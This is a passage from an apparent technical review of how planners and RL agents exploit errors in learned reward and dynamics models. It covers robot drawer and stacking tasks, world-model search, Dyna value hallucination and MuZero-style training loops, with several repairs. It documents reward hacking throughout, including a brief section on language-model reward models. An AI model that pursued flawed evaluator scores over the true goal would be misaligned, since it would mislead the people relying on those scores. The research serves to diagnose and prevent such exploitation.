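On the window task, noise lowers true plan return by 0.33 standard deviations, and selection by the reward models raises it by 0.7 to 1.0. On the other tasks, noise lowers it by 0.7 to 2.2, and selection recovers only part of the loss. So a reward model can rank proposals better than chance and still leave the robot worse off than if it had not searched.

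On the drawer task, selection itself makes results worse when the reward is learned. Summed over an episode, the selection gain is −151 with a reward learned from 500 synthetic labels and −373 with one learned from human labels, compared with +632 with the true reward.

### Two patterns of exploitation

In recorded drawer episodes, the robot fails in different ways. With synthetic labels, the hand rises into a corner of the workspace that the training data never covered, and stays there. The reward model scores that corner highly. As search becomes more intensive, the learned score of the executed episode increases while its true return falls. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the extremal failure described earlier, in which optimization leads outside the range where the evaluator works.

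With human labels, the arm pulls about 10 cm in front of the handle without touching it. The learned score of the executed episode falls together with the true return, as it does in the plate task. The planner picks a plan whose high score depends on all 20 of its actions, executes one action, and then switches to another high-scoring plan. The robot never collects even the learned reward predicted for those plans. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step, but they have not proved either mechanism.

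The plate task complicates the second interpretation. Its selection gains are positive, so the chosen plans were better than the average proposal over 20 steps, and the loss appears in the horizon gap. Planning with the true reward uses the same short horizon and reaches 1,139. The learned reward model must therefore cause the loss by leading the robot into states from which the rest of the episode goes badly.

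Someone who monitors a planner by comparing its learned scores at different search strengths would notice a problem on the plate task, but on the drawer task with synthetic labels the same comparison would look like progress.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Bakshi and Bose set aside 10% of the labelled pairs and checked how often each reward model ranked them correctly. The model trained on 300 human labels got 97% right, the highest accuracy of any they trained, and it produced the robot that never opened the drawer.

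Three controls on the same 300 pairs show that the failure came from the 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. When the researchers ordered the clips correctly in all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The result was the same when they dropped 55 random pairs. When they dropped the 55 close pairs and ordered the rest correctly, hard search never opened the drawer. The failure therefore came from missing information about the order of near-equal clips, not from wrong labels. The planner needs this order because it compares 256 small variations on one plan. Held-out accuracy mostly measures the easier skill of telling clearly different clips apart.

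Bakshi and Bose then tested the reward models on the planner's own proposals. The model trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the proposals' true returns. If scores and returns are both normally distributed, it would rank about 52% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. The usual checks can also understate how well a model scores proposals. The Hopper reward model correlated at only 0.08 with the true reward of single steps in the labelled data, but at 0.66 with the returns of the proposals.

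Even a test on proposals can overstate how well the reward model ranks them if it uses states the cloned policy visited rather than states search visited. In every setting where search did harm except HalfCheetah, the reward model ranked proposals worse in the states that hard search visited than in those the cloned policy visited.

The gap is common in robotics. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) covers roughly 150 verifiers, its term for anything that judges robot behaviour, and reports that every agreement rate it collected was measured on candidates that nobody had optimized against the verifier. It recommends searching for inputs that a verifier wrongly accepts, and describes research on how far robots can exploit learned verifiers as largely undeveloped.

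Research on language models has found a similar problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models tend to cause reward hacking when they are accurate on a standard dataset but not on the outputs of the model being trained. In reward hacking, true quality falls as the learned reward rises. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) weights ranking mistakes by the harm they do during training. The weighted measures usually predict the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy does, but sometimes still only weakly.

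### Longer search in a learned dynamics model

Tian and colleagues study three publicly released world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, which predict image features instead of pixels. In their standard setup, CEM runs for 30 iterations, each of which samples 300 sequences of 25 actions and selects the 30 best-scoring ones as the elite. They execute the planner's current plan after every iteration, always from the same starting state, to test whether more search improves it. Benchmarks usually report only whether the robot finally reaches the goal.

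In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM, the success rate over 148 problems peaks at 0.56 after 11 search iterations, then falls to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost, the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, falls throughout the search. The true cost, measured the same way from the image the simulator produces, rises after iteration 11.

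These averages don't show how often the search discards a working plan. CEM finds a working plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan fails on 64 of those. In all 61 cases where the researchers could compare the two plans, the failing one had the lower predicted cost, so CEM worked as intended when it preferred that plan.

When 50 candidates from single iterations were executed, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10. At iteration 20, the average was 44%. As the search narrows to plans with similar predictions, the remaining differences in predicted cost are mostly model error, and the planner chooses between plans based on those differences.

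On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues traced the error to the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both and underestimates by half how far an action changes the position, though its validation loss was normal. In the failing plans, the search exploits this error by choosing actions that are too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.82.

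Seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some iteration. These seven include all three world models and both CEM and MPPI. The other six lost at most 8%. On PointMaze, a maze task, CEM with DINO-WM lost none of its 50 solved problems. This fits *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which measured practically no gap between predicted and true cost for CEM on the same task. The results on Wall show that this robustness does not extend to every task.

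A stronger optimizer does not always exploit its model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners on a simulated navigation task and finds that they all overestimate their returns by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon. It finds no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimizer to MPPI, a sampling-based planner, increases the overestimate.

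Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found that a gradient-based planner exploited the learned evaluator in a simulated maze with a four-legged robot. The first 10 optimization steps reduced the executed plan's distance from its target from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps, that distance had risen to 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept shrinking.

Liu and colleagues then used the same frozen world model to rank eight plans at each of 300 states. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.41 for action sequences from the training data and −0.03 for plans that the optimizer had produced. As with the learned rewards, an evaluator that could rank ordinary plans could not rank the plans produced by a search.

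### Why predictions do not expose bad plans

An obvious safeguard is to inspect the final plan's predicted outcome and reject the plan if the outcome looks wrong. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems that CEM had already solved, where every later plan either still worked or had begun to fail. They used AUROC to measure how well various scores separate failing plans from working ones. AUROC is the probability that a random failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a random working one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

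| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

In the Cube task, a robot arm moves a cube to a target. Novelty scores are meant to flag inputs unlike the training data, but they can detect little here because the search selects plans whose predicted outcomes look like the goal. On Wall, for all but one of the failing plans, the predicted end state is as close to the training data as a real image is.

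Failing plans are slightly easier to recognize from their actions on Wall, where many use actions that are too large. Limiting every sampled action to the training range raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52, but lowered it on Cube from 0.64 to 0.61. Only 3% of actions on Cube fall outside the range, so the failing plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

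### Repairs for a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose's simplest idea was to replace the exponential weights that MPPI computes from scores with linear ones. This made little difference at a given distance between the selected plans and the proposals, so how far the search moves matters most. Their calibrated rule therefore sets the search strength by testing the reward model on the planner's own proposals.

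The test uses 100 pairs of proposals, ranked by a person or by the true return. If the reward model agrees on a share c of the pairs, the estimated correlation between scores and true returns is

ρ̂ = sin(π(c − ½)),

and the estimated error spread is √(1 − ρ̂²) times the spread of the scores. With agreement on 75 pairs, ρ̂ is 0.71 and the error spread is 71% of the score spread, which leaves room for a moderate search. With agreement on 52, ρ̂ is 0.06, the error spread is 99.8% of the score spread, and the planner hardly searches. At 50 or fewer it doesn't search at all. At each step, the bound explained earlier turns the estimate into a temperature.

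Another repair, the cautious ensemble, is to train five reward models on the same labels and score each plan by the average of their scores minus one standard deviation. This penalizes plans that the models score differently.

| | HalfCheetah | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search, no repair | 262 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
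| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated search strength | 357 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |

The ensemble works on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the robot reaches unfamiliar states and the five models disagree. It fails on the plate task and with human labels, where the models mostly make the same mistakes. The models' disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

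Calibrated search was the safest repair, succeeding in every run on the arm tasks in the table. It did so mostly by searching less, and with human labels it did not search at all. In all four columns, the robot would have done better with the cloned policy alone. On Hopper, however, calibrated search beat the cloned policy (539 against 502). On the window task, it kept only part of the gain from ordinary search.

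The calibration also depends on who ranks the pairs. The results in the table use rankings based on the true return. When one researcher calibrated a reward model trained on that researcher's own labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10. Part of the problem was that both researchers called about 70% of the pairs ties. The pairs they did rank were the easy ones, so the reward model looked better than it was. After correcting for the ties, the drawer also opened in all 10 runs with the first researcher's rankings.

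On the drawer task, search became worthwhile only with better labels. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) had proposed collecting human comparisons on trajectories from the current planner. Bakshi and Bose tried this with a budget of 500 labels. They trained a reward model on 250 recorded pairs, ran the planner with it, and spent the other 250 labels on the resulting episodes. Hard search then scored 834 instead of 504. Combined with the cautious ensemble, it scored 975, which beat the cloned policy's 898 and was about the same as the score with 2,000 labels on recorded data. They tested this on only one task, and without the ensemble the drawer still stayed shut in 2 of 10 runs.

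### Repairs for a learned dynamics model

The equivalent repair for a dynamics model is to execute the planner's plans and retrain the model on what happens. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with a gradient-based planner and DINO-WM. Success rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze but didn't change on Wall or on PushT, a task of pushing a block into place. Training on recorded data with small changes chosen to maximize the prediction error worked better, bringing success to at least 92% on all three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to a smoother cost surface, which matters for a planner that follows gradients. Their results do not show whether retraining would help CEM on the tasks where Tian and colleagues saw it fail.

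Tian and colleagues leave the world model as it is and check each plan against its own prediction. The world models they use predict one state for each block of five actions. A small network, trained on recorded data, looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the actions between them. If a plan contains five moves that add up to 10 units, but the predicted states are only as far apart as in recorded blocks that add up to 4, the prediction and the plan don't match. The planner adds this mismatch to the cost:

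c̃(a) = ĉ(a) + β · (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) · r(a),

where ĉ is the predicted cost of plan a and r is the squared difference between planned and estimated sums, averaged over the blocks. The ratio of their standard deviations across the current candidates puts the two on the same scale, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The network estimates sums because single actions leave no trace. Moving one unit at the start of a block or at the end leads to the same next state. A version that estimates each action separately reached 0.64 on Wall, against 0.76 for the sum.

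This round-trip check adds between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time. The table shows the seven combinations that lost at least 14% of their solved problems.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost by the final plan | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
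| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |

On Wall with CEM, the check beats both stopping the search at its best iteration (0.56) and penalizing disagreement among five dynamics models (0.61). It helps little on Reacher, where the actions are joint torques and their effects don't simply sum.

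The check can also reduce success where the planner was working well. With JEPA-WM on PushT, it lowered success from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring how many solved problems a planner loses, which means executing many plans from the same starting state. That is easy in a simulator and much harder with a physical robot.

The figures in the table come from executing a single plan to the end. In normal use the robot replans, and the standard Wall setup also stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate. Under those conditions, CEM's success rate on Wall by its second plan is 0.88 without the check and 0.89 with it. On Cube the check still helps when the robot replans, raising the success rate from 0.70 to 0.81.

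Longer search weakens the check too. Success on Wall with the check drops from 0.76 to 0.65 when the search runs for 60 iterations instead of 30. This may be because the network behind the check is also a learned model with errors, and the planner now optimizes against it as well.

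## How do evaluator errors enter a policy trained on simulated experience?

An evaluator error affects search at decision time only when the search considers a plan that triggers it. Training on simulated experience can spread the same error to the stored values and actions of distant states. Value updates copy the error from one state to the next, policy updates favor actions that the reward model scores highly, and simulated trajectories diverge from what would really happen.

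### One false reward in Dyna-Q

Suppose the robot works in a long corridor and the discount factor is 0.9. Docking at one end truly earns 5 points. A button at the other end does nothing, but the learned reward model gives 10 points for pushing it. Docking and pushing the button both end the episode, and every other step earns 0 points.

Dyna-Q starts with all values at zero and α = 1. The robot has already driven along the corridor, and now it pushes the button once, which sets the value of pushing to 10. A simulated step from the neighboring cell into the button's cell then gets a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Simulated steps from the next two cells get values of 8.1 and 7.29. If the updates happen in this order, only three are needed, and the robot doesn't have to move between them.

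| Steps from the button's cell | Best value in Dyna-Q | Best estimate of a two-step search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 0 |

The two-step search in the table adds up two predicted rewards and has no learned value function, so the button misleads it only in the button's cell and the cell next to it. Dyna-Q compares 10 · 0.9ᵏ, where k is the distance to the button, with the equivalent figure for the dock. It heads for the button from every cell where the button is at most six steps farther away than the dock. The two-step search's short range also prevents it from planning toward a distant dock. With a value function trained on the same rewards, it could head for the dock from farther away, but the button could also mislead it from farther away.

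If pushing the button didn't end the episode, the robot could push it forever. Pushing would then be worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, and the robot would prefer the button even if it were 28 steps farther than the dock.

A false penalty spreads much less than a false reward. If the reward model gave −10 for the push, the penalty wouldn't affect the cell's value as long as the robot had any better action there, because the update rule takes the maximum over actions. Underestimates therefore tend not to spread unless every route passes through them.

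### Values of states the agent never reaches

False values can spread even when the reward has no errors. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) study dynamics models that predict states that don't exist or that the agent hardly ever visits. They call the values of such states hallucinated. Real experience never corrects these values, so they depend on how the value function was initialized and how it generalizes.

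The test environment, Borderworld, is a 42 by 42 grid with a goal in the centre that gives a reward of 1. A ring of unreachable cells surrounds the reachable ones. The agent's model was perfect except that it let the agent walk into this ring, and all values started at 1. With a discount of 0.9, a simulated step into the ring is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The true value of walking 20 steps to the goal is only 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14, so an agent beside the wall prefers to walk into it.

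The experiment compared versions of Dyna that differ in which states' values they use as targets for updates. A forward model predicts where an action leads, so the agent updates the value of a real state towards the value of an imagined one. A backward model predicts which state and action could have come before. With it, an agent can start from a real state, imagine a chain of predecessors, and update the value of each towards the rewards along the chain plus the value of the real state at its end. Errors in the values of imagined states then can't directly affect the values of real ones.

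In results averaged over 30 runs of 250,000 steps, the three versions that update real states towards imagined ones soon stopped improving. They assigned high values to states along the border, although the only real reward is in the centre. The two versions that always take their targets from real states collected far more reward.

Borderworld was built to produce this failure, so the results on ordinary benchmarks matter more. For those benchmarks, Aminmansour and colleagues learned the dynamics model from 100,000 recorded steps and didn't deliberately add errors. On Catcher and Puddleworld, two simple games, the three vulnerable versions did worse than the same agent without simulated updates. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, two of the three did better than that agent. Safe targets aren't enough to ensure that simulated updates help. A backward version that looks only one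 step back never updates a real state towards an imagined one, but it still did worse on Puddleworld than the agent without simulated updates, probably because it passes real rewards back too slowly.

### Policies that follow the reward model's errors

Agents like Dreamer also train a policy directly. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) fit the reward model to recorded data and then train the policy entirely inside the world model, so the policy gets no real outcomes to correct it when the reward model's scores are wrong.

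Training can use the evaluator's scores to update a policy in two ways. If the dynamics model is a neural network, then, as Zidan and colleagues explain, training can pass gradients of the long-term value estimate back through the imagined trajectory. These gradients show how a small change in each action would change the estimate, and training adjusts the policy to raise it. The REINFORCE algorithm instead samples whole trajectories and makes the actions in high-scoring ones more likely.

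Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate harmless from harmful reward errors for REINFORCE. Suppose that each observed reward contains fresh random noise that averages zero. The estimated gradient is still right on average, and the extra variance shrinks in proportion to the number of trajectories. Now suppose instead that the reward model adds a fixed error b(s, a) whenever the agent takes action a in state s. The average gradient becomes

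∇J + ∇B, with B = E[Σ γᵗ b(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here J is the true return and B is the total error the policy collects. More trajectories make the estimate of this sum more precise but don't remove ∇B. As in search, an error that is the same everywhere does no harm if all episodes have the same length, but one that depends on what the agent does pushes the policy towards overrated behaviour. A trained reward network's errors are of this second kind, and they persist because the network gives the same input the same score every time.

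### A robot that learns to open the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with reward models that judge camera images. They fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers. A physics simulator supplied the dynamics, as in Bakshi and Bose's search experiments, so errors from a learned dynamics model could not affect training. The main reward model, Robometer, estimates the probability of success from eight frames of an attempt and the instruction. Each training run used 5,040 attempts.

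For comparison, the researchers trained the same initial policy in the same way on the simulator's own record of whether the task was done. They then tested some of the policies on a physical robot arm, running 120 trials per row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: right drawer | Simulation: wrong drawer only | Robot: right drawer | Robot: wrong drawer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
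| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer made the policy better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. The success rate rose steadily, so tracking it alone would have hidden this problem. The physical robot opened the wrong drawer 14 percentage points more often with Robometer than with the true reward, though with this many trials the gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 points.

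Robometer's overall accuracy didn't reveal this error either. It scores a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures are attempts that get nowhere, which are easy to recognize. It scores a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the exponential weights described earlier, where an attempt with score r gets weight exp(r/β). When β is large, training changes the policy only a little, and a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, both above the overall average of 0.32.

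These averages imply that the remaining failures scored about 0.18. If every attempt gets the average score of its type and β is 0.5, the weights are about 3.6 for a success, 3.4 for a wrong drawer and 1.4 for any other failure. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, close to what the training runs produced. This can happen even if Robometer scores the right drawer higher, as long as it scores the wrong drawer well above the clumsy attempts that training replaces.

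In a second task, the robot has to stack a red cube on a block while a similar cube lies next to it. The initial policy chooses a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mostly replace right ones, and the relevant comparison is between Robometer's scores for the two. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that Robometer would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

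Stronger optimization can also lower the success rate. In a restricted version of the drawer experiment, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences, each producing different movements. One training algorithm settled on the sequences with the highest scores. These mostly opened the wrong drawer, and the success rate fell in both runs.

### Errors that grow along a simulated trajectory

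To generate a long trajectory, a dynamics model must use its own predictions as inputs, so an early mistake affects everything after it. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot and a humanoid on imagined trajectories of 100 steps, or two seconds of movement. A fixed formula computed the reward from the predicted speed, joint torques, contacts and other quantities, so any false reward came from the dynamics model.

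Early in training, the predicted reward rose above the reward the policy actually earned in the simulator, because the policy exploited small optimistic errors in the model. The gap later narrowed as Li and colleagues kept updating the model with new data from the policy. The policy's overconfident behaviour led to more than 20 collisions on average during this online learning, so they did it only in simulation. The finished policies worked on the physical robots without further training.

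*World Models* (David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2018) is an early source for the name of this problem, model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned dynamics model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them in the opposite order. The paper proves that, for large enough sets of policies, such a pair practically always exists unless the model ranks all policies exactly as the environment does or rates them all the same. A neural network policy can vary continuously in a huge number of ways, so a developer can hardly expect a learned model to have no reversed pairs. But the theorem doesn't establish how much return is lost to a reversal, or whether training will find it.

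### How large the loss can be

Timor and colleagues limit the cost by treating dynamics and reward errors separately. Let Ĵ be the return a policy gets in the learned models and J its return in the real environment. Let ε_r be the largest error the reward model makes on any state and action, and ε_d the largest distance between a predicted and a true next state. Then

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_r / (1 − γ) + ε_d · γL_r(1 + L_π) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))).

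The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how much the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change per unit change in their inputs. The first term adds up a reward error of ε_r at every step, discounted by γ. The second term accounts for errors in the state. A state deviation of 1 changes the policy's action by up to L_π, and the two changes together shift the next state by up to K = L_f(1 + L_π). After t steps the total state deviation is at most ε_d(1 + K + … + Kᵗ⁻¹), and the formula adds up its discounted effect on the rewards.

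The bound assumes deterministic dynamics and requires γK < 1. With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1, L_π = 0.1 and L_f = 0.9, each unit of reward error can lower return by 10 points, and each unit of dynamics error can lower it by 91. If L_f rises to 1, the figure for dynamics error rises to 990. If L_f is 1.02, the condition fails and the bound gives no guarantee. Systems in which small differences grow quickly, such as a robot about to fall over, can easily violate the condition.

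If the bound holds with the same limit b for every policy that training can choose, the policy that looks best in the learned models is at most 2b worse than the best one, because its estimate can be up to b too high and the best policy's estimate up to b too low. However, b depends on the worst errors anywhere, while developers usually measure average errors on recorded data. Training may lead the policy to the places where errors most exceed that average.

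The bound held in all 525 test cases that Timor and colleagues constructed, but it was usually much larger than the actual difference in return. That difference was 1.5% of the bound in the median case, although it came very close to the bound in a few cases.

The same formula suggests how to divide a budget between recorded transitions, which train the dynamics model, and reward labels. Assume that the errors shrink as powers of the sample sizes, with ε_d proportional to N_d^(−α) and ε_r to N_r^(−β), and that the samples cost c_d and c_r each. The split that minimizes the bound satisfies

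N_d / N_r = (α/β) · (γL_r(1 + L_π) / (1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))) · (c_r/c_d) · (ε_d/ε_r).

Buying more labels makes more sense when labels are cheaper or when the discount factor is lower, because a lower discount factor gives dynamics errors less time to build up. In a small synthetic environment, ten times more data cut the reward model's mean squared error by a factor of nine but the dynamics model's by only 22%. This result comes from only one environment, where the reward was a single number and the next state had many dimensions.

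The formula is a better guide to direction than to exact numbers. On a set of standard control problems, its ratio of transitions to labels was typically about 2,000 times too high, because it relies on worst-case constants. It also assumes that more labels make the reward model more accurate, but if the labelers share a misconception, more labels make the model reproduce that misconception more precisely.

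### Which repairs reach a wrong reward model?

Shorter simulated trajectories give dynamics errors less time to grow. In Aminmansour and colleagues' experiments with a fixed model, the multi-step backward version did best with trajectories of intermediate length; very short ones spread real rewards too slowly. Li and colleagues got better walking policies with 100-step trajectories than with Dreamer. They attribute Dreamer's difficulties partly to its shorter trajectories, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

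Short trajectories also rely more on the value function. If they all start from recorded states and stop after five steps, a state that first appears at step five supplies a value for other states' updates but never gets an update itself, so its value can stay arbitrary even if the dynamics model is perfect. If the reward model scores a state wrongly, shortening the trajectories doesn't correct the score. In the corridor, one-step simulated updates were enough to spread the false 10 points.

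An uncertainty penalty lowers the simulated reward wherever the dynamics model is uncertain, for instance where several trained models disagree. Li and colleagues suggest uncertainty-aware models as a remedy for the exploitation they saw, but didn't test them. The penalty doesn't lower a false reward in a state that the model predicts with confidence. The wrong-drawer failures arose with exact simulator dynamics, so there was no uncertainty about the next state and the penalty would have been zero.

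Checking where reward models disagree doesn't reveal the mistakes they share. The cautious ensemble had the same limitation in search. On the drawer task, Robometer and RoboReward-8B each gave wrong-drawer attempts nearly the same average score as successes, so comparing the two models would have done little to reveal the error.

Mixing in real experience helps when the environment reports the true reward, but it may not be enough. Every Dyna agent in the Borderworld and benchmark experiments also learned from each real step, and the simulated updates still did damage. When the reward comes from a learned model instead, that model's errors affect the scores of real trajectories too. The policies in *CriticHack* learned to open the wrong drawer even though all their trajectories had correct dynamics.

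The most direct way to correct dynamics errors is to update the dynamics model on states the new policy visits. This worked for Li and colleagues, though the process involved those collisions. Aminmansour and colleagues updated their models every 32 steps. This generally helped the versions with a forward model, but the versions that update towards imagined states still did no better overall than an agent without simulated updates. As the model improves in the region the agent now visits, it can get worse elsewhere. The reward model must be updated separately, with new judgements of what the policy does.

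Developers can also stop the policy from collecting a false reward repeatedly. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trains robot policies in imagination with a learned classifier that gives a reward of 1 at every step where it judges the task solved. The imagined trajectory ends as soon as the classifier is more than 90% confident, so the policy can't keep collecting rewards after that. In the corridor example, ending the episode this way reduced the value of the button from 100 to 10. Ending the episode doesn't help the agent recognize a false success, however. Robometer's published training method ends an episode when its estimated probability of success exceeds 60%, and in one set of drawer attempts the estimate passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of real successes. Policies trained with that method also opened the wrong drawer more often.

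Luo and colleagues therefore recommend testing the reward model before training. A developer runs the initial policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compares the reward model's average scores for each group. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace, training will probably make them more common. The test needs between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video. It correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. But the developer has to know which kind of failure to look for.

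When the test detects a problem, the reward itself has to change. Weaker optimization only delays the damage, because wrong-drawer failures kept increasing as the policy moved further from where it started. One option is to train a separate success classifier on correct outcome labels, which raised success without raising wrong-drawer failures. Another option, which needs no labels, uses software to reset the scene after each simulated attempt. The software puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place and renders the images again for Robometer to score. In the new images, an attempt that opened only the upper drawer looks as if nothing had happened.

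With this change, the trained policies opened the right drawer in 31.3% of simulated attempts and only the wrong one in 16.0%, almost the same as with the true reward. On the physical robot, the figures were 18.3% and 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. The method needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, and it removes only the credit for moving the wrong objects. Any other errors in Robometer's scores remain.

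## What happens when the same search chooses actions and supplies training data?

Some agents search before every action and then train their networks on the results. These networks guide later searches, so an evaluator error that misleads one search can also enter the training data and affect later ones. The loop can correct the error if the agent takes the overrated action and the outcome reveals its actual value.

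### From search results to training targets

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, searches with the exact rules of the game, while its successor MuZero searches with a learned model. Both train a policy to reproduce the visit counts of the search. Suppose the robot in cell A runs 50 passes and tries "right" 40 times, "down" 8 times and the other two moves once each. The training target for the policy in A is 80% right, 16% down and 2% for each of the others. The next search uses the trained policy as its prior, so it concentrates on "right" from the start.

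In Atari games, MuZero's search also supplies the estimate at the end of each ten-step value target. With a discount factor of 0.99, if that estimate is 20 points too high, the target is about 18 points too high.

Because the agent usually executes the moves that the search favours, it tends to find out when they are overrated. If a move leads to lower rewards than the search predicted, those rewards enter the value target and lower the value estimate. When the reward model ignores the wet floor, this correction doesn't happen, and training on the visit counts also makes the policy favour the door. The next search then starts with a stronger prior for the same mistake.

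In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues measured how much each use of search contributes to MuZero's performance. They trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a small board, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0% and the full MuZero 100%. A variant that only looked one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. Deeper search raised this to 68.5% when it only supplied policy targets, and to 66.7% when it only chose actions during training. Search therefore shapes the trained networks through both the targets and the situations the agent experiences, and an evaluator error can enter through either.

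### Fresh targets from old data

MuZero can also learn more from games it has already played. Its Reanalyse procedure reruns the search on stored states with the latest networks and replaces the old policy and value targets. The recorded actions and rewards stay the same.

Suppose a stored trip shows the robot moving down from A, and the latest networks overrate moving right. The new search spends most of its passes on "right", so the policy learns to move right in A. The stored trip can't correct this, because it only shows what happened after the robot moved down. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) points out that agents never execute these refreshed targets, so experience may never correct the errors that the search exploits. The robot will discover the mistake if it returns to A and follows its new policy, but an agent with many possible states may not return to that one.

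Reanalyse also takes a lot of computing. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that similar algorithms typically rerun the search on at least 99% of the samples in every network update. Its agent, BMPC, reruns the search on only 20 samples at every tenth update and stores the new targets for later use. With 256 samples per update, this averages 0.8% of samples. These reruns add 10–20% to training time, and more frequent reruns brought little further improvement.

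### A planner that collects data for another policy

TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, plans with MPPI. In its standard setup, each round of planning compares 512 plans of only three steps, 24 of which come from a learned policy. Like its predecessor TD-MPC, it relies on a learned value function for whatever follows the end of a plan. The agent stores what happens when it executes the first action, and the value function learns from the stored steps with the target

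r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)).

The planner chose the action that led to the reward r and the next state s′, but π(s′) is the action the learned policy would take next. The value function therefore uses the planner's experience to estimate the learned policy's return. If the planner always steers right in s′ and the learned policy would steer left, no stored step shows what happens after steering left. The estimate then depends on how the network generalizes. Training also pushes the learned policy towards actions with high estimates, so it tends to find actions whose value the network overestimates.

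To guard against this, TD-MPC2 trains five value networks and uses the lower estimate of two randomly chosen ones as the target, according to *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026).

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *TD-M(PC)²* that large overestimates remain. They compared the value estimates at the start of an episode with the learned policy's average return over 100 episodes run without the planner.

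| Task | Numbers in each action | Estimate exceeds true value by |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand (one-legged robot) | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, sloping ground | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

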